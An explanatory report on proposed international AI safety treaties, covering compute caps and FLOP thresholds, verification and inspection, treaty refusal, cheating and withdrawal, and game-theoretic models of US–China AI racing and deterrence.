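# Would international AI safety treaties constrain only the states that comply? The arguments for and against global compute controls and regulatory bodies

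## What would an international AI safety treaty limit?

In an international AI safety treaty, states would agree to limit how they and the companies under their jurisdiction develop the most advanced AI systems, and to let each other check compliance. No such treaty exists, but several groups of researchers have drafted proposals. The proposals cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Everyday applications already in use would mostly continue.

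The most detailed text so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks). The drafters concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

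Their main worry is that people could lose control of such a system, and that everyone might die as a result. Experts disagree about how likely that is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which a minority of respondents at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. A government that doubts this risk might still want a treaty, because the same limits could slow mass unemployment, a destabilising contest between great powers, or the misuse of AI for weapons.

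Any government could restrain its own companies without other states' agreement, but a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that almost any lasting restraint needs international checks. The fear of falling behind also underlies the standard objection to a treaty, that its limits would hold back only the states that obey them.

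### Why compute is the usual target

A frontier model is a set of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers pass huge quantities of text and other data through the model and gradually adjust the parameters to improve its outputs. Developers begin with pre-training on a broad dataset. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks and usually takes far less computing. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference.

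A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips (specialised processors for training and running AI) to train but only a handful to run, Barnett writes. Much of the design of the proposals follows from this difference. Training takes place in a few large buildings full of expensive machinery. Afterwards the model is a file, about one terabyte for the largest models that companies have published for anyone to download. A government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model might have no way of proving it to a rival. It is therefore far easier to prevent such a model from being created than to contain it later.

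Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, the computing power they use to train or run a system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why a regulator would choose to limit compute. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can find them and suppliers can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm. Inspectors can also count chips and measure their speed, and very few firms make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, identify where production is most concentrated: one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips.

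The same chips can be used for both training and inference. Most AI compute already went to inference in 2024, and Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. A treaty that rationed chips to limit training would therefore also restrict services it was not meant to cover. To avoid this, inspectors need some information about how the chips are being used.

### What a FLOP threshold is

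A compute cap forbids training runs that use more than a stated amount of compute, measured in total FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer. "FLOP per second" measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works, while a run's total FLOP depends on both that speed and how long the run lasts.

A treaty can limit the total computation used in a training run, measured in FLOP, or the number of chips in a cluster. Policy papers count chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at a number format common in AI work. Ten thousand H100s would take just under four months to reach 10^26 FLOP at full speed, and nearly eight months at half speed. The MIRI draft limits both quantities, allowing 10^24 FLOP for a training run and 16 H100s or their equivalent for a cluster outside monitored sites. The two rules support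 each other, because a cheat who stayed within the chip limit would need about two years of uninterrupted running at full speed to reach the training limit.

There is no agreement on where to set a cap. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, so the lowest of these caps would forbid another run of that size.

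Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but that no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a proxy. A fixed compute limit allows more capable models over time, because better algorithms and data extract more ability from the same number of operations. Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require 10^25 in about two years at the slow end, or about seven months at the fast end. Finke (2026) therefore points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap below common practice would not stop AI from improving. To address this, the MIRI draft lets officials revise its thresholds and also restricts some AI research, a step its drafters call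 controversial and "normally a bad idea".

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has suggested measuring ability more directly. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a series of capability thresholds, with developers having to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates the proposal to 30 November 2026. Capability would be measured by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Such a threshold would not become outdated whenever someone found a better algorithm, but a suspicious foreign government would find it harder to check. An inspector can estimate FLOP from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but needs access to the model to measure perplexity.

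### Pledges, reporting duties and binding limits

States and companies can commit to such thresholds more or less firmly. The OpenAI proposal is among the less binding commitments. In it, the company pledges that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and invites other developers to say the same. A developer that later changes its mind mainly risks damage to its reputation. OpenAI also describes the weakness of acting unilaterally. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards, and it says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

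A reporting duty is firmer because the law requires it, but it doesn't forbid anything. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to share the results of tests in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. No publicly known model had reached the higher threshold by early 2024, and a company that crossed it could have continued training after filing a report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. States could also have a duty to report to one another. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their treaty in which the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs before accepting any cap.

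A binding limit makes a training run that exceeds it unlawful in itself. In international law, "binding" means that a state has consented to an obligation and wrongs the other parties if it breaks it. An obligation can be binding even if no one can force the state to comply. Finke, taking a deliberately pessimistic case, assumes that great powers in an AI agreement would face only minor material constraints and would comply mostly to protect their reputations. Even then, a treaty would add something to a pledge, because it fixes in advance what counts as a breach and can give the other parties a right to inspect.

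No binding international cap on frontier AI exists. LawAI, a legal research institute, records that The Elders, a group of former politicians, and the late Pope Francis both called for a binding AI treaty at a time when such calls didn't specify what it would control. Proposals have since become more detailed, but negotiations have not kept pace. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* placed international compute proposals at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage", and in July Finke described efforts towards an agreement as still very early. Existing international organisations "can recommend but cannot compel", according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, which cites the AI for Good programme of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, as an example.

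### The main proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten divide any such agreement into rules, an institution that applies them and settles disputes, and technical means of checking and enforcing compliance. The proposals differ a good deal in which part they start from.

Under a cap on training compute, parties would forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP and keep large clusters of chips in data centres that others can monitor. Other plans would create an inspecting agency, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites around the world. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one such plan, by Belfield, for an International AI Agency. A less direct approach is to certify countries. An international body would judge whether a country's regulation of AI developers meets a common standard, and members would restrict trade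 in AI chips and AI products with countries that fail.

A treaty could move frontier development from competing companies to a single joint laboratory controlled by many states, and bar everyone else from the work. The best-known version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, a 2023 plan that appears in the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI at roughly human level in all domains.) A full halt would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence, at least until it is safe. Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC plan, now argues for prohibition, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act before another warning shot.

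These families overlap. The MIRI draft aims for a full halt, using a compute cap and an inspecting body to achieve it. According to Barnett, a government that only wants to slow or steer AI development needs largely the same monitoring equipment as one that wants to stop it. If so, a milder limit would not reduce inspection much unless the parties also accepted much weaker assurance that others are complying.

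### Refusal, cheating and withdrawal

The complaint that a treaty would bind only the states that comply can refer to three different situations. A state may never join, and the treaty does not bind such a non-party. A state that has accepted the treaty, called a party, may secretly break the rules while remaining a member. Or a party may withdraw openly, and often lawfully.

Suppose a government wants to train a model at ten times the permitted compute, in a data centre with 50,000 chips. If it never joined the treaty, it has no reason to hide the building and inspectors have no right to enter. Proof that the data centre exists would change little, but other states can keep chips from reaching it or offer the government enough to make joining worthwhile. If the government is a party and cheats, it will hide the site or lie about its purpose, so the other parties need inspectors, intelligence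 and protection for whistleblowers to find out in time. If it withdraws, it may have built the data centre openly and legally while it was a member, and an embargo would come too late to keep it from getting the chips. The remaining parties then depend on terms they agreed years before, such as how much notice a leaver must give and what happens to its chips.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has faced states that refused to join, cheated or withdrew. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. Iraq signed and then ran a secret weapons programme. North Korea signed, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Stricter inspection of members might have exposed Iraq's programme earlier, but it could not have stopped India, which was not a member.

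States can disagree about whether a country has withdrawn from a treaty or is violating it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state may leave a treaty on the terms the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no terms for withdrawal, states generally may not leave. North Korea says it left the NPT, but many of the other parties have never recognised the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation. The MIRI draft tries to make such disputes matter less by keeping states that withdraw subject to the same measures against dangerous AI development as everyone else.

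## What is the argument that a treaty would bind only the states that obey it?

Critics of AI treaties usually argue that it makes little difference whether rivals refuse to sign or sign and cheat, because either way one country slows down while its rivals do not. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, Thierer (2023) predicted that many governments would never give up advanced AI while their adversaries were developing it. He and Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute later concluded in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". In August 2026, the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* applied similar reasoning to newer proposals.

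None of these critics sets the argument out formally. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Rival states will refuse to join the treaty, or will join and cheat.
2. The other parties will not detect the cheating in time, or will not punish it.
3. The cautious state will keep its promises.
4. The resulting gap in AI capability will matter greatly to the cautious state's security.

Therefore the cautious state should not bind itself.

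Cheating on a treaty is more dangerous than refusing to sign it, because a state that complies keeps limiting its own AI development until it discovers the violation. If China refuses to sign, the United States can decline too, or the treaty can take effect only once both have joined. The United States then has no treaty, but it is no worse off than before.

### The evidence for refusal and cheating

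Thierer's evidence that states refuse to join treaties comes mostly from weapons. Russia announced that it would not comply with a ban on "killer robots", weapons that attack without a human decision, and the United States, Britain, Israel and Australia also opposed one. More than 30 countries stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning land mines, among them the United States, China, Russia, India and both Koreas. In these cases, governments declined to give up weapons they expected to need. Several of the holdouts are democracies, so the cases do not show that authoritarian states are the ones that refuse.

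McBride and Thierer also cite China's later refusal to sign a non-binding blueprint on military uses of AI. But according to Thierer's own study, China had endorsed a vaguer call to action in February 2023, at an earlier conference in the same series. China's willingness to endorse these documents seems to depend on what it would be expected to do.

Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, reports that Chinese policymakers seem to think runaway AI acceleration is still a long way off, and that Chinese companies are hurrying to catch up with American ones. A general slowdown therefore has little appeal for them. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. American critics fear nearly the opposite, that a treaty would let China catch up. Negotiators would have to find terms on the gap that both governments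 could accept.

Thierer cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a treaty that states cheated on. The Soviet Union signed it and immediately began a huge secret weapons programme, and South Africa and Iraq also ignored it. He acknowledges that the convention has no real means of enforcement. It also has no inspectors, so the Soviet case shows what a determined state may do when nobody is checking. Most AI proposals include much more checking.

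### Detection and punishment

Critics' reasons for expecting AI cheating to go unnoticed have changed over time. In 2023 Thierer thought computing power was too easy to obtain, and he cited a 2016 article in writing that AI research could take place at home on ordinary consumer hardware. His claim is a poor guide to frontier training. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October 2026 opinion article by researchers who think a pause is feasible, estimates that a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond today's best models. The researchers concede that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on a single computer.

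By 2025 McBride and Thierer accepted that state-of-the-art training takes vast resources, though they thought this was changing rapidly. They put more weight on the difficulty of inspection. To check compliance, they argue, a foreign government would probably need to examine models, datasets and proprietary code, and competitors are very unlikely to allow it. Companies had already refused requests for early access from the first AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models. This is a serious objection to a treaty about how models behave, but a weaker one to a compute cap, which inspectors can check without access to the model.

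R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues more broadly that no one could tell a compliant AI research programme from one that breaks the rules. It says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which the great powers used to limit their fleets between the world wars. The paper rejects the number of parameters in a model as a measure, but treaty drafters mostly propose counting computing operations and chips. Chips are closer to tonnage, but still an imperfect equivalent because the same chips can train models or run them.

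Even if the other parties caught a state cheating, they might do nothing. Thierer points out that Russia and China can block action in the United Nations Security Council. The Free Beacon argues that cyberattacks are already so common that no sane leader would give up advanced defensive tools and trust others to punish an attacker. But Thierer also expects states to act outside the United Nations, through sanctions, export controls or sabotage. His example is Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged Iran's nuclear programme and that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel. He worries that such attacks could escalate, but they would still punish the cheating state, so his study gives some reason to doubt that cheating would go unpunished.

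### How much the gap would matter

All three texts treat falling behind as a grave danger. Thierer quotes a commission set up by Congress, which warned in 2021 that facing AI-equipped adversaries without AI would be "an invitation to disaster". Under a compute cap, a country would keep the systems it already had and face an opponent that might be one or two generations ahead. The commission's warning is about having no AI, so it does not establish how dangerous that gap would be.

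The Free Beacon gives a more concrete example, in which Chinese hackers used an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, to attack Taiwanese government websites. The attack is evidence that AI already matters in conflicts between states, and that a treaty would come too late to stop the use of existing models. It is weaker evidence about future training, because the hackers' model was already in circulation and a cap on training would have left it available to both attackers and defenders.

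The conclusion also depends on a judgement not included in the four premises, namely that falling behind is a worse risk than an unrestrained race. McBride and Thierer make this judgement openly. They consider fears about AI's effect on democracy overblown and think AI is unlikely to create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats. The Free Beacon accepts that AI carries "immense risks" but denies that the proposed remedies would reduce them much.

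Someone who shares Scher and colleagues' fear of human extinction will weigh the same facts differently. A rival that would cheat under a treaty would presumably also race without one, and having to hide might slow it down. On this view, the cautious state should ask whether an imperfect treaty is more likely to end in catastrophe than the race it would otherwise face.

### Why would only one side comply?

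The critics assume, with little argument, that the cautious state would keep its promises. But McBride and Thierer write that when nations' security or prosperity is under threat, "they cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments", which, taken literally, includes the United States. Thierer also says that nobody can know how much governments spend on covert AI projects, and that this is "equally true" of his own government. If both sides cheated, the treaty would fail, but it would not put the United States at a particular disadvantage, so the critics need to explain why only one side would cheat.

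The usual reason is that democracies are open. In the United States, a court can order officials to obey the law, journalists can investigate an unexplained data centre, and an engineer who knows of a secret training run can go to the press or to Congress. In a one-party state, the argument goes, the leadership could silence all of them. A democracy's promise would therefore be easier to check and harder to break. McBride and Thierer's remark about illiberal nations seems to depend on similar reasoning, although they do not state it.

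This could be a claim about law, about detectability or about will, and the evidence for each is different.

As international law, a treaty binds all its parties equally, so any legal difference must come from their domestic systems. *Local detours on a narrow path* examines a treaty plan by the campaign group ControlAI and finds that it makes unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work. The plan relies partly on independent national agencies, and it is hard to see how a Chinese agency could be independent of the Communist Party. This matters most for the leadership's own secret projects. Chan notes that China already makes developers register most new public-facing models and pass a series of tests before release, so Beijing could probably impose a cap on private companies at least as easily as Washington could. American law can also change quickly, as when the duty to report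 large training runs ended after only fifteen months.

Openness more clearly makes violations easier to detect, though it does not prevent secret programmes. American intelligence agencies collected telephone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013. Both sides can cite this case, one for the long secrecy and the other for the disclosure. A treaty can narrow the gap between open and closed states by providing inspectors and chip records where there is no free press. Openness also helps democracies by giving other governments more reason to believe their promises, which should make a deal easier to reach.

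Willingness to comply has less to do with the type of government. A government will comply without a court forcing it to if it thinks slowing down is in its own interest, and will look for a way out if it doesn't. In September 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing seemed keen to slow down. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes President Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". It also cites Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, who says China's government has rejected calls to slow down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. President Xi Jinping had nevertheless warned in June of a "loss of control" of the technology.

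The argument that a treaty would bind only the states that obey it is therefore most convincing when it rests on the difficulty of detecting violations. Making violations easier to detect is also the most a treaty's design can do to reduce the asymmetry between states that comply and states that don't.

### Unilateral and mutual restraint

Advocates often reply that critics are attacking a unilateral pause, which hardly anyone has proposed. In Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that the United States and China negotiate a pause that each could verify, and the opponent keeps answering that America cannot pause alone.

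Alexander supports this with statements from three prominent advocates. The campaign group PauseAI asks for an international treaty that China must also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a halt, writes that he does not want any one country to stop by itself and fall behind. David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at a recent round of protests, proposes a sequence of conditional agreements, first among company leaders, then between the United States and China, and finally worldwide. In *Pause For Thought*, his summary of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, Alexander had already described a pause as a ban by "participating governments". That wording allows for governments that do not participate, and they would see a pause among the others as an opportunity.

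The reply fits some critics better than others. The Free Beacon concludes that "Unilateral disarmament does not work" after discussing two proposals. That objection applies to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that, as the Free Beacon describes it, would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. It does not apply to the writer Sebastian Mallaby's call for an AI equivalent of the NPT, because Washington would negotiate that treaty with China and other powers.

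The bill is also an exception to Alexander's claim that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, although its export ban might slow other countries too. House Speaker Mike Johnson was talking about American law when he told reporters that rushing AI regulations into law would lose the race to China, so an objection to acting alone was relevant.

A milder version of the complaint applies to McBride and Thierer. They warn that if the United States agrees to new limits, other nations will take advantage and may race ahead. Those nations could race ahead only if they did not accept the same limits or did not keep to them, so the rest of the article has to show that one of these would happen. Thierer's 2023 study is harder to fault on this point because it discusses refusal and cheating directly.

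Alexander grants that China might refuse a deal, or agree and then secretly break it. Conditional agreements deal with refusal fairly well, since no one has to stop until the others do, but they deal less well with cheating. Once one side breaks the treaty, the other is restraining itself alone until it finds out and responds.

Suppose two countries stop large training runs, and after two years one of them secretly restarts. The other notices eight months later and needs four more months to restart its own programme. By then it has spent one of the three years as the only country holding back. Better monitoring would shorten the eight months, and keeping chips and staff ready would shorten the four, but some delay would always remain.

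Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint under a treaty is rational for a state only if it has enough confidence that its rival is also constrained. Even without trust, that confidence could come from inspection, or from knowing that a cheating state would gain little before the others caught up.

A treaty could also narrow the leading country's advantage even if no state cheated. While the leader is held at the cap, the country behind it can lawfully improve its models until they reach the same limit. That country can also build more chip factories, unless the treaty restricts chip production. McBride and Thierer's fear that rivals will catch up is therefore partly about the treaty's terms, and perfect compliance would not remove it.

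### The questions behind the premises

Each premise turns on a question that evidence can at least partly answer:

1. For refusal and cheating, are there terms under which both the United States and China would expect to do better inside the treaty than outside it?
2. For detection and punishment, how many chips would a dangerous secret project need, for how long, and could other states notice and respond before it succeeded?
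3. For the cautious state's compliance, would its own agencies keep to the treaty, and how quickly could it resume development if a rival did not?
4. For the gap, how much military or economic advantage does a lead of a given length bring, and how fast can the state that is behind make it up?

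## When does restraint by one state give another an advantage?

Suppose two rival states can each race to build more powerful AI or hold back. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, assign each outcome a value and work out what a state should do, given what it expects the other to do. As an illustration, say each state gets 70 if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 100 for winning and the other gets 20 for coming second. If both race, either may win, and each gets 60 on average.

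Racing also risks a catastrophe that would harm both states, such as losing control of a very capable system. Suppose the chance is 5 per cent if one state races, 10 per cent if both do, and zero if neither does. A state's expected payoff is the value of the outcome times the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, minus the loss from a catastrophe times the chance of one. If racing alone is worth 100 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, a state that races alone expects 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90.

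The table gives one state's expected payoff in all four outcomes, for three different costs.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 14 | 44 |
| 600 | 70 | 65 | −11 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 45 | −31 | −46 |

At a cost of 100, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 90 instead of 70 if the rival holds back, and 44 instead of 14 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 44 each, although they would get 70 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that critics of treaties usually describe.

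At a cost of 600, a state does best by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, the state gets 70 by holding back too and 65 by racing, but if the rival races, it gets −6 by racing and −11 by holding back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each state will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will too.

At a cost of 1,000, a state does better by holding back, whether its rival races or not. It would still want a treaty, because its payoff falls from 70 to −31 if its rival races.

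With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the loss from a catastrophe reaches 500. Above 700, restraint is a state's best choice whatever the other state does. A higher chance of catastrophe has the same effect as a larger loss. If the loss stays at 100 and two racers are always twice as dangerous as one, the prisoner's dilemma ends when a lone racer's risk reaches 15 per cent, and above 20 per cent a state should hold back whatever the other does.

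The dispute over treaties is therefore partly about how dangerous AI is. Two advisers could agree on exactly what inspectors can detect and still disagree about a treaty because one puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 25.

### When states disagree about the danger

Governments can disagree in the same way about how harmful a catastrophe would be, which gives them different payoffs. Suppose one state puts the harm at 1,000 and its rival puts it at 100. If the cautious state holds back while the rival races, the rival gets 90 and the cautious state gets −31, each by its own estimate. The cautious state's restraint gives its rival an advantage here, as the critics say, but joining the race would leave the cautious state worse off, at an expected −46.

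If the cautious state put the cost at 600 instead, it would expect its rival to race and would reluctantly race too. Persuading the rival that AI is more dangerous could then help as much as better inspection. Chan reports that Chinese policymakers think runaway AI is still a long way off, which suggests that Beijing may see the danger as fairly low.

The illustrative numbers also apply only if both states would rather hold back together than race together, and some governments might not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, leaving aside the danger, two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players only 1. Being unsafe in every round earns more both for each player and for the pair, which game theorists call deadlock. A treaty cannot help in a deadlock, because neither side wants mutual restraint. In that experiment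 the risk builds up over the race, and two safe players do better overall than two unsafe ones only once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 per cent.

### How much confidence does a state need?

In an assurance game, a state's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If the harm from an AI disaster is set at 600 points, a state gains 5 points by holding back when its rival does too and loses 5 when the rival races, so it should hold back if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. At 550 it needs to be 75 per cent confident that the rival will hold back, and at 650 only 25 per cent, so a state that fears AI more can accept a treaty with weaker checks.

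*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is this kind of game, which it calls a trust dilemma. In its example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it overtakes gets 0. These payoffs strongly favour cooperation, since a state would hold back if it thought its rival had more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. The example illustrates a trust dilemma, but whether the real contest is one depends on the paper's argument about the dangers of racing.

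Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He considers a race that is already under way, in which each side assumes the other will continue. A catastrophe would hurt a state as much if it waited as if it raced, so the harm cancels out when the state compares the two choices and gives neither side a reason to wait, however severe it is. Tan expects that smaller AI disasters would not slow such a race either, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

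In the table's illustrative numbers, a state that drops out of a two-way race lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent. Suppose instead that the risk is 10 per cent whether one state races or both do. Against a racing rival, a state then expects 54 points minus a tenth of the catastrophe's harm if it races, and 18 points minus the same amount if it holds back. The harm cancels out of the comparison, so racing is better by 36 points however severe the catastrophe would be.

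If the rival would also stop, the cost matters again. Racing alone brings 90 minus a tenth of the cost, which is less than the 70 from stopping together whenever the cost is above 200. So even if Tan is right that dropping out does nothing to reduce the risk, his argument is mainly against holding back alone. Two states that fear a catastrophe enough would still prefer to stop together, provided each could be confident that the other had stopped. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which the states choose before the race begins. In that model, cooperation becomes stable once the cost of losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first.

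### When one state is ahead

Rival states are rarely evenly matched, and a leader and a follower may choose differently even if they fear AI equally. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause, with no risk of catastrophe, or race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they win. Racing gives a state a better chance of beating a rival that pauses. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely.

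In the model, when two equal states compete in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if that ratio were about 8.9. The difference between the two thresholds is one measure of how much a treaty could add. Both thresholds fall when the outcome of the race is harder to predict, because speeding up is then less likely to decide it. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

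If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader does best to pause even if the follower races, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The follower does best to race, which raises its chance of winning from about 12 per cent to 38. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". It is close to what American critics fear, but in the model the leader pauses willingly and is still more likely to win.

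Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see AI as dangerous, which would make a stable pause more likely. Their evidence includes statements by researchers, opinion polls and the American executive order of October 2023, although that order has since been revoked and is weak evidence of how Washington sees the danger now. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also treat the race as a single decision by two unified states, whereas real governments can change course as they learn more and have elections to think about.

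### How a race erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race that most later models of AI competition build on. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster for everyone.

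In the model, a successful project is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. The value of a rival's success depends on how hostile the teams are to each other. At maximum hostility, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at zero hostility it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose two teams are maximally hostile to each other, and differences in ability can matter as much as differences in caution. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it rises to 80 per cent. If the two teams are only half as hostile, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

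If the two hostile teams know each other's abilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Treaty inspectors could give states this kind of information, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Their result applies to teams that are still racing, so the danger might arise if a treaty collapsed after years of inspections.

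In the model, when abilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of hostility. A leader that is 0.3 ahead has a safety level of only 0.3 at maximum hostility, but 0.6 at half that hostility. A larger lead therefore lets a state be more careful, and an American official could use the model to argue for widening the lead before slowing down.

The model leaves out several things that matter for a treaty. Its teams cannot agree to stop, only one can win, and only the winner's precautions count. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, which makes risk-taking more attractive than it would be to a state that expected to survive defeat but not a disaster. The model shows that competition can lead rational teams to accept very high risks, but its percentages depend on the chosen inputs and are not forecasts.

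### When does cheating pay?

Let G be what a party to a treaty gains if it cheats and nobody notices, and C what it loses if the others catch it, both compared with keeping the rules. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p) × G − p × C on average. That is negative, so cheating fails to pay, when

p > G / (G + C).

If a state would gain 10 by cheating undetected and face a penalty of 30 if caught, the chance of detection must exceed 10/40, or 25 per cent, to deter it. If the gain rises to 100 and the penalty stays at 30, the chance must exceed 100/130, or about 77 per cent. The parties could bring the threshold back to 25 per cent by raising the penalty to 300.

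Wagman similarly argues that because perfect verification is impossible, a treaty should make cheating detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying becomes the rational choice. How much detection is needed depends on what a state expects to gain by cheating. A treaty that would deter a state from seeking a small commercial advantage might not deter one that expected to dominate the world.

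The penalty for cheating can simply be that the other state starts racing too. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that cheats undetected gets 90 instead of 70. If the other state catches it at once and also races, both get 44, so the cheat loses 26. Cheating therefore lowers a state's expected payoff if the chance of detection exceeds 20/46, or about 43 per cent. If the loss from a catastrophe is 600, cheating would bring a state only 65 even if nobody noticed. That is less than it would get by complying, so a state that really fears AI needs less monitoring.

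The formula assumes that the others catch the cheat early enough to deny it the gain. If the cheat keeps the gain and is punished only afterwards, cheating is worth G − p × C. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, the chance of detection must then exceed a third to deter cheating. With a gain of 100 and the same penalty, the cheat still gains 70 even if detection is certain. A state that expected its secret project to put it beyond punishment would care only about avoiding discovery before the project was finished.

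### How far ahead is the United States?

The usual measure of the American lead over China is how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and put it about 8 months behind. The two estimates are fairly close, although they combine different tests.

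Both may understate the lead. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Epoch dates models by their public release, while American companies often wait months to release their best models. It suggests adding about two months to the lead. In autumn 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might widen to nine months, as Washington limited Chinese companies' access to rented chips and American developers made their models harder to copy.

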